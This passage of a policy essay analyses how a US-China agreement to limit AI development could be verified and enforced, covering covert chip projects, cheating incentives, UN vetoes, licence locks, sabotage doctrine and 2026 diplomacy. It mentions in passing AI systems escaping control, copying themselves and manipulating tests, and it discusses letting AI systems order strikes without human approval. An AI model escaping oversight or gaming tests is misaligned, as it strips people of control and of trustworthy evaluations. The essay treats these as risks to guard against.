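However, 500,000 chips are only 0.25 per cent of the world's stock. If China had hidden the full 1.5 per cent, or 3 million chips, the same rule gives a delay of less than six years. The delay would be longer if AI did most of the research, because fewer chips would then also mean fewer researchers. Even so, the claim that a hidden project would need more than a decade seems much less secure for 3 million chips than for 500,000.

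Better methods would shorten the wait. Suppose that legal researchers had k times as many chips before the deal as the covert project has now, and that the methods reaching the project improve by a factor r each year. The project can then get as much from its chips as all those researchers got from theirs after

T = ln(k) / ln(r) years.

| Yearly gain from better methods | 500,000 hidden chips (k = 200) | 3 million hidden chips (k = 33) |
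|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 13 years | 9 years |
| 3-fold (historical trend) | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 27-fold | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |

The project would still have to do the remaining work from that point to superintelligence. But catching up would take ten years or more only if the methods reaching the smaller project improved by no more than about 1.7-fold a year, which is well below the historical trend.

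The decade therefore depends on holding back new methods as well as finding chips. The AI Futures Project wants legal progress to come from bigger training runs, which a covert project can't copy, and Romeo Dean, one of its authors, has accepted that slowing new methods would depend mostly on regulators. Some methods also work only at a very large scale. But under Plan A's publication rule, any efficient method that regulators let through would reach the covert project too.

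A covert project does get harder in some ways as time passes. Its chips would fail, perhaps mostly within about five years, and it would have trouble replacing them. The longer it ran, the more chances employees would have to reveal it. A project with 500,000 H100 chips would also need roughly 700 megawatts, including cooling, which is about the output of a medium-sized power station.

### Who decides that it is a breach?

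The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force only if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States vetoes the decision. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so the United States and China could each veto such measures against themselves.

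They could also protect their allies, as Russia protected Syria. A country that hosted data centres for American companies might reasonably expect the United States to protect it in the same way.

The UN Security Council has once found a way round the veto. As part of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it agreed that any one of several governments could bring back the Council's old sanctions by complaining that Iran was not complying. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help the accuser. France, Germany and Britain used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China declared the move invalid. An AI agreement would need the two leading powers to accept such a procedure for use against themselves, whereas the permanent members had accepted this one for use against Iran.

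The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would avoid the politics of accusation, but false alarms could undermine it. Suppose a monitoring network reviews 1,000 sites every week, and each review has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Inspectors would get 52 false alarms a year on average. If a real violation happened once a decade, there would be more than 500 false alarms for each violation, and governments would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

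The trigger would work better in stages. After a first anomaly, the host could be required to explain it in writing, and a second could lead to an inspection. Harsher measures would follow only if the host kept inspectors out for longer than, for example, 24 hours. Nobody would have to prove what had happened inside the building, because refusing entry would itself be the breach, and an innocent host could resolve the matter by letting inspectors in. The rule would need an exception for a site under attack, provided the cameras and sensors kept running. Otherwise, a government in Iran's position would have a fair complaint.

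### When does cheating pay?

Let G be what a state gains from a breach that the others fail to stop, L what it loses if they catch it, and p the probability that they do. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL

so cheating does not pay when pL > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > G / (G + L). If the gain equals the loss, the others need a 50 per cent chance of catching the cheat. If the gain is ten times the loss, they need 91 per cent, and if it is a hundred times the loss, 99 per cent.

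Catching a state that cheats is only useful if the other states also agree on what they have found and act in time. Each of these three steps has to work about 97 per cent of the time for there to be a 91 per cent chance that all three work.

A slow project is easier to deter because inspectors get more attempts to find it. If their chance of finding it is the same every year, a little over 21 per cent a year gives them a 91 per cent chance over a decade. If better methods let the project finish in two years, inspectors need about 70 per cent a year for the same overall chance.

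Ordinary sanctions are weak against a decisive prize because a state can suffer them and still win. Suppose that a state the others have caught still has a chance q of finishing. The condition becomes

pL > (1 − p)G + pqG.

Even if detection is certain (p = 1), a state is deterred only if its loss, L, exceeds qG, the gain from finishing multiplied by the chance of finishing after exposure. If the gain is ten times the loss, no amount of inspection will deter a state that has more than a 10 per cent chance of finishing after it is exposed. A state that finished might also be able to make the others lift their sanctions. An effective response therefore has to stop the project, not just punish the government behind it.

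The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project in its scenario would have a less than 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth starting. At 10 per cent, that conclusion holds only if the gain from success is less than nine times the loss from failure. A reader objected that China would gain anyway, because the deal would slow America down. But China could get that benefit by signing the deal without cheating, and would risk losing it if a covert project were exposed.

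G also depends on what a government believes. If it thinks a superintelligence built secretly and in a hurry would escape its control, building one may be worth nothing to it. This belief is probably the best hope for any of these agreements. But another reader pointed out that two governments that feared AI would agree on a lower ceiling, and each might still see an advantage in going slightly above it.

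### What could the others do in time?

| Response | Speed | Position under the UN Charter | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips and trade | Years, as existing chips wear out | Generally lawful, since the Charter bans force and not a refusal to trade | Usually low |
| Locks that need several states' keys | Minutes to a month, depending on how long licences last | Lawful if the state agreed to the locks | Low, unless a shutdown looks like the start of an attack |
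| Data centres within a rival's reach | Hours to days | Lawful if the owner destroys its own chips; doubtful if a foreign army does it | High |
| Cyber or military attack | Hours for a missile; often months of preparation for a cyberattack | Force is unlawful without Council approval or a claim of self-defence; lesser sabotage may still violate sovereignty | Very high between nuclear powers |

The other states could also drop their own limits and resume training. That would reduce the cheat's head start but end the agreement, so it is more useful as a threat.

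### Cutting off chips and trade

An embargo would work against almost any country except the United States and China, the two that matter most. Nvidia is American, and China makes some of its own chips and refines most of the world's rare earths, so either could hurt the countries that tried to isolate it.

A chip embargo is a reasonable answer to a slow covert project, because a cheating state needs far more than one training run and falls further behind every year without new chips. Smugglers do get round embargoes, and Epoch AI estimates that they supplied about a third of China's computing, but smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price. An embargo also leaves existing chips running, so it would do little about a government that expelled the inspectors from a full data centre.

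An embargo can also lead to war. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. A government that thinks its future depends on AI could see a chip embargo as a similar threat.

### Locks with several keys

A locked chip runs only while it holds a current licence, which the keyholders sign electronically. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a version of Plan A in which American chips need regular "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need them from the United States. A hostile or incompetent government in either country could then halt the other's AI overnight.

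Sharing the keys reduces that danger. Suppose five states hold keys and a licence needs four signatures. One state can't stop the chips on its own, but any two can. A cheat with one ally would still need signatures from two of the other three states. If a licence needed only three signatures, a cheat with two allies could keep its chips running even if the other two states refused to sign. Negotiators would have to decide whether they feared blackmail more than a cheat protected by its allies. They would probably also want separate licences for chips that serve hospitals.

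A government planning to cheat might disable the locks first. But inspectors could test random chips for tampering, and a chip that runs without a valid licence is very good evidence of a breach. The locks would then help with judging the breach even if they failed to stop it. They can't help with hidden chips that manufacturers made before locks were introduced.

### Data centres within a rival's reach

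Plan A's main deterrent is to place American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This is meant to protect a world whose computing, in the scenario, grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought cites an estimate that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

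Forethought doubts that the threat would work at that speed. The victim might need days to confirm a violation, and by then the cheat could have finished its model or copied it elsewhere. The cheat could also fly in troops to defend its data centres. A third power would complicate things further, because if Europe had to put some data centres within reach of America and some within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe on its own.

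The most serious doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat. The deal depends on each side being willing to strike even though it would lose its own data centres in return, whereas nuclear deterrence is meant to stop each side from striking. The attacker would also have to destroy the other side's chip factories and robots, which by then could mean most of the physical economy. Afterwards each country would have only the chips it had kept in storage. On the scenario's figures, China would go from more than half as much computing as the United States to a tenth as much, so an American threat is easier to believe than a Chinese one.

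Plan A has a better answer to this problem than its critics acknowledge. The rival would move in to seize the chips and their owner would destroy them to prevent that, so neither would have to do something purely self-destructive. But this answer doesn't cover a model that the cheating state has already copied to another location, and it still involves an army crossing a border.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would remove the risk that people hesitate, but hesitation can also prevent a mistaken attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Forethought also suggests stopping the growth in chips first and letting methods improve slowly, which seems wiser. Governments could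 add chips later if that proved safe, but they would be unlikely to agree to scrap chips that had become a large part of their economies. The drawback is that methods would keep improving, and a covert project needs better methods more than anything else.

### Sabotage and attack

Article XII of the MIRI draft would let parties sabotage forbidden AI development through cyberattacks, seize or disable chips, and use military force. They would have to limit harm to civilians where they could, take no territory, and state publicly what they were targeting and what would make them stop. Other parties would promise not to treat these actions as provocations.

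Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that a superintelligence would arrive too quickly for states to wait. That is a very broad reading of the law. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and although some governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, training a model is not an armed attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. A treaty could not override this limit, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other agreements. A party might consent in advance to an attack on its own soil, but lawyers would dispute whether that consent was still valid if the party later objected.

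Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would behave this way without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the expectation that rivals would sabotage the project deters a state from trying to dominate the world through AI. Rivals might start with spying, then covertly spoil training runs, then attack power or cooling, and bomb data centres only if the rest failed. The three recommend making these steps known in advance and building data centres away from cities. Hendrycks considers Plan A's compute destruction a special case of this idea.

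Attacks on data centres look feasible. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found relatively cheap attacks could disable today's leading data centres for months. Deterrence is harder, because AI development has no clear equivalent of a missile launch and each side would have to guess which training run would provoke an attack. Sabotage also doesn't erase what researchers know, and a nuclear power might strike back if its most valuable industry were attacked. Bombing can also leave inspectors unable to monitor a state's activities, as it did in Iran.

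Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction can reply that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes rules for it, and that following an escalation ladder that starts with spoiling a training run is less dangerous than improvising in a crisis. A delay of a few months could also be enough to restart talks. These are fair arguments for agreeing on limits to sabotage, but not for relying on it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that serious people proposed a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but nobody started one. The reader expects states to cheat in quiet, deniable ways that never quite justify an attack, which seems more likely than an open break.

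### States that never joined

A treaty can't create duties for a state that hasn't accepted it, as Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms. Inspectors have no right to enter such a state, which can keep them out and train a model of any size without breaching the treaty. A former member is in much the same position once its notice period ends, except for any duties that the treaty extends beyond withdrawal.

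The UN Security Council can bind states outside a treaty. In 2004 it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, whatever treaties they had signed. It could in principle order inspections of data centres too, if none of its five permanent members vetoed the order.

Without inspectors, members can still watch a state from outside, but they would learn little about what its chips were computing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without anyone's cooperation.

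Members could also offer trade in exchange for inspections. India never joined the NPT, and after its first nuclear test, in 1974, suppliers formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which in return put many of its civilian reactors under IAEA inspection but kept its weapons and military reactors exempt. Members of an AI agreement could similarly sell locked chips to outsiders that accept inspection. The contract would give inspectors the right to enter, and the seller could refuse to renew the licences if the buyer kept inspectors out.

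This should work for the many countries that import their chips. A country with its own chips and factories would have little reason to accept such a contract. Members that feared what it was building could offer it a share of the benefits, try to slow it down, or consider an attack, though they would have no clear legal basis for one.

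## Would the leading AI powers accept these rights?

Neither the United States nor China has offered to let the other inspect its AI development. In the autumn of 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Other governments called for outside checks on AI companies, but they didn't promise to admit foreign inspectors either.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

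Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced new talks on AI as a formal result of that summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Both governments confirmed the talks in September, at the end of Xi's state visit to the United States. China calls them the AI Dialogue, and the White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for any AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which barely differ apart from the name. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Washington said the next exchange would be "by" November, and Beijing said "in" November.

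The channel is still mostly an idea. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that, as of mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

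Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The article mentions no separate session of the dialogue, so the exchange promised for November may have been only the presidents' own conversation.

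The public positions of the United States and China remain far apart. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

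Smaller powers have asked for more. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories also want outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks. They suggested that UN members consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

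On 23 November, Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, attended by more than 250 representatives of governments, companies and other groups (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes his request as a call to begin discussions. The summit's Call to Action mainly urged governments and investors to spend more on AI capacity in poorer countries. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

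None of these three initiatives contains a right of inspection. The 21-country statement comes closest, but it does not require any country to admit inspectors. None has terms for leaving either, because no government has taken on an obligation that it would need to withdraw from.

### What the United States would gain and lose

Inspection would let Washington learn things about Chinese state laboratories that it now has to learn from satellites and spies. Vice President JD Vance has said he doesn't know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma", in which two rivals would both benefit from a deal but neither can be sure the other will keep its word. A right to inspect is the obvious response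 to Vance's worry.

But the United States would have to accept inspectors too, and its record suggests it would demand exceptions. When the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no such right. The law also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. If Congress did the same for AI, China would presumably claim the same exception, and each government could use it to keep inspectors out of the laboratories the other most wanted to see.

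American law also complicates the right to leave. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can avoid the Senate vote by making an agreement on executive authority alone, but the next president can abandon it just as easily, as Trump did with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Washington could therefore make an executive agreement faster than a treaty, but China would have less reason to rely on it.

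### What China would gain and lose

A slowdown would give Chinese companies time to catch up, and inspections would show Chinese officials how American laboratories work. China might also get better access to chips in return for joining. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China could still refuse. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security, so its leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

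China accepts some foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites its civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA carries out treaty-based inspections alongside Chinese regulators. Those regulators belong to Party-led ministries and aren't independent, but the arrangement has worked reasonably well. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian sites to offer, and the IAEA has no right to look for others.

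China's options after leaving an AI agreement would depend on its chip supply. Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind, but he says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because they want to build up a domestic supply. If they succeed, China could leave an agreement without losing its suppliers, and inspectors would learn less from American companies' sales records. Export controls may therefore give the United States an advantage today but make a later agreement harder to verify.

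### What other countries and the companies want

Most countries have no frontier laboratories, so they would lose few secrets to inspectors and would learn more about systems that affect them. Because they give up little by supporting inspections, their signatures are weak evidence of what the United States or China would accept. A few of these countries have leverage because they matter to the chip supply. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology before they help enforce a deal made by others.

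Poorer countries may care more about getting computing power than about inspecting it. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of chips shared by several countries. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that, just before the summit, a UN scientific panel advised governments that they could adapt open models or build smaller ones for particular tasks. A country that gets its chips through an agreement can't easily leave it, so it would probably value a guaranteed supply more than a generous withdrawal clause.

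Inspection appeals to AI companies because it could make their rivals slow down too. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others, which a common rule with inspections would prevent. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" through action within companies, between companies and governments, and eventually worldwide. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, considers his concern genuine but thinks it fair to ask whether a leading company that wants the race to slow is also protecting its position.

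The same companies would have to show inspectors the methods that much of their value depends on, and they could not withdraw from a treaty their government had signed. They will probably prefer to choose their own evaluators and be able to redact the reports, as Anthropic did with METR. American companies could also challenge inspections in court. The law on chemical inspections lets officials get a warrant if an owner refuses entry, and Congress could write the same rule for data centres.

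### Why the side that is behind has more reason to agree

A government will compare any deal with what it expects from an unrestrained race. Suppose that winning the race is worth +100 to a country, losing it is worth −100, and a catastrophe that harms everyone is worth −300. If the country expects to win with probability w, provided there is no catastrophe, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at c, racing is worth

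V = (1 − c) × 100 × (2w − 1) − 300c.

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing to the US, if it expects to win 80% of the time | Value to China, if it agrees and expects to win 20% of the time | Value to China, if it disagrees and expects to win 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +60 | −60 | +20 |
| 10% | +24 | −84 | −12 |
| 15% | +6 | −96 | −28 |

Suppose also that a deal prevents the catastrophe and divides influence between the two countries, so that terms worth +30 to one are worth −30 to the other. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and both sides expect the United States to win, any terms worth between +24 and +84 to the United States are better for both countries than racing. China would accept an even split, worth zero to each, but the United States would accept one only if it put the chance of catastrophe above one in six.

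If China is more confident and expects to win 60 per cent of the time, it will reject any terms worth less than −12 to it. The United States still wants at least +24, so no deal is possible. But if both governments raise their estimate of the danger to 15 per cent, terms worth between +6 and +28 to the United States would again suit both.

These invented numbers help explain a disagreement over Plan A. The critic who objected that the plan had no way of settling disputes also doubts that China thinks it is losing. He puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity supply, industrial robots and much else. One of Plan A's authors conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, or if it didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But if China caught up, the author added, the United States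 would have more reason to want one.

That reply is sound if both governments know which of them is behind. If both think they are winning, neither feels any pressure to agree. Inspections could correct a mistaken belief, but they could also show the leader that its lead is larger than it thought, making it less willing to continue.

### Can they check each other without giving away secrets?

The leader has more to lose from inspection because it has more to reveal. If inspectors saw something in its training code that helped a rival cut an eight-month gap to four, the leader would lose half its advantage by letting them in. It will therefore want inspectors to see very little, while a government that is behind would like them to see a lot. Both governments will also suspect that some inspectors work for an intelligence service.

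Some Chinese researchers take the same problem seriously. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to be free of politics, because people still have to decide where to draw the red lines and whose test data to use.

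Shih and colleagues, a group that includes American, Chinese and British researchers, published the most direct attempt at an answer on 24 November, for the Safe AI Forum. They discuss three approaches that the two countries could combine, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which presumably range from human auditors to cryptographic checks and equipment inside data centres. They say that the methods differ in maturity, and they don't present any as ready for the two governments to adopt. They write that finding arrangements both would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The mix of nationalities is encouraging, but the researchers were not negotiating for their governments.

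The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that large data centres could be checked once engineers have built simple monitoring hardware for each site and a data centre that both sides have verified, where they can run checks on confidential data. Rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, would face severe political obstacles because no army wants a rival to examine its equipment. Compliance with the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions is therefore among the things the two countries are least able to check.

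Some Russian experts are more sceptical about verification in general. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an IAEA for AI was unlikely. He considers verification practically impossible because advanced projects are secret and AI has both civilian and military uses, spreads quickly and can be built into a huge number of other systems. His argument is convincing for finished models, which anyone can copy, but less convincing for the largest training runs, which still need thousands of chips. Kozyulin was also talking about a comprehensive ban, and it would be easier for an agency to monitor only large data centres.

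### The dispute over Plan A

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but can't give the state a reason to keep following it as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks Washington would refuse these same concessions. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

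Friedman also thinks the plan treats the United States as if the president could order it to comply. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear the companies' complaints. China's government can direct industry, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. In his view, Plan A needs each country to acquire the other's strengths within about three years. According to the plan's own assessment of verification, developers have either not started or fallen behind on some of the essential work, such as methods for physical inspection.

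Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3 to 15 per cent. That answers the charge of naivety, but it doesn't show how the two governments would get from their present positions to signing. Friedman's argument also has a gap. If both governments agree about who is ahead and fear a catastrophe enough, some terms would benefit both, as in the example above. They might still fail to reach those terms because neither trusts the other to comply, and inspection can solve that part of the problem.

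Plan A's other critic worries that the two governments, each given the power to destroy the other's data centres, might use it for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might calculate, for example, that it depended less on AI chips than the United States did and would gain an advantage if both lost them. Chinese leaders might also fear an impulsive American president.

He also objects that the monitoring equipment would let governments read much of what people ask AI systems. Plan A would reserve computing equal to only 100,000 H100s worldwide for consumer services that promise to keep no data. A Plan A author replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, and that the plan would still work if these services got a much larger share. This looks like the easiest of the disagreements to settle, because inspectors need to know what kind of work the chips are doing but don't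 need to read what customers type. However, a separate law would be needed to stop the host government from reading it.

### Agreeing on when to stop

Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body against money laundering, thinks the two countries can make a pact without trusting each other. They are unlikely to agree on privacy, censorship or military use, but neither would benefit if AI systems began copying themselves, evading control or helping people make biological weapons. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing. Verification wouldn't have to be perfect,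 as long as the chance of being caught cheating and the consequences made compliance the better choice.

Wagman's pact has a political advantage over a fixed limit, because a government can sign it without slowing down right away. It also fits the two governments' public statements better than Plan A does. But most of Wagman's warning signs are visible only from inside a company. METR, for example, needed staff interviews and confidential data to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The pact would therefore require more access than a compute limit, even though it would require less restraint, at least at first.

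FATF, where Wagman worked, is a possible model that was created without a treaty. Its members examine one another's laws and banking supervision, and publish a list of countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with those countries. That pressure works well on countries that depend on foreign banks. It would have much less effect on the United States or China, which could withstand a bad report.

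### Smaller steps

Friedman proposes that cooperation with China start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and a notice period for leaving. The two governments have already agreed in principle on the easiest measure.

| Step | What a government reveals | What its rival learns | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | That something has gone wrong, if it chooses to say so | A danger that might spread | The US and China have agreed to set up a channel |
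| Shared tests | Its testing methods, and perhaps some results | How the other side judges danger | The US expects to exchange methods with China; 21 countries want tests to be mandatory |
| Trial inspections | One civilian data centre, for a limited time | Whether the equipment and procedures work | Outside experts have suggested them, but neither government has offered one |

Incident reporting and shared tests let each government decide what to disclose, so a government that wanted to hide a dangerous project could take part in both without mentioning it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that the EU, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but that such reporting doesn't replace outside verification.

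During the Cold War, some small steps replaced inspection and others led to it. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Less than two months later, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They had hoped to ban all tests, but the Americans wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets would allow no more than three. Because the treaty left out underground tests, it needed no inspectors, and both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have likewise exchanged yearly declarations since 1987, and the convention still has no inspectors.

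A second nuclear treaty had the opposite outcome. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground tests, but they couldn't agree on how to check the limit. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure one explosion. They then wrote detailed inspection rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

The main difference seems to be that in 1988 the governments already had a rule and needed to find out whether they could check it. The new channel for AI incidents has no such rule, so it doesn't push the two governments towards inspections. It could even let them claim that they had dealt with the problem. A trial at one data centre in each country would be more likely to lead to wider inspections. It would test whether inspectors can confirm that nobody is running a training job above a certain size. The governments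 could set that size above anything they were currently training, so that neither had to give up any work. Either could also leave at short notice, because a partner that has closed no laboratories loses little when the other leaves.

The leading AI powers would have to choose a rule before engineers could build all the verification tools they need. Amodo explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that some tools can check several kinds of rule but others work for only one, and asks governments and companies which claims matter most. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority and precedent to close the gaps quickly once governments want to.

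Going step by step may be too slow. The treaty on underground nuclear tests took sixteen years to come into force, and several AI forecasters think systems able to replace the best human researchers could arrive in 2027. A trial that began soon could at least let inspectors find faults in their equipment before China or the United States depended on it, but it would reveal very little about whether either government would open a laboratory it wanted to hide.
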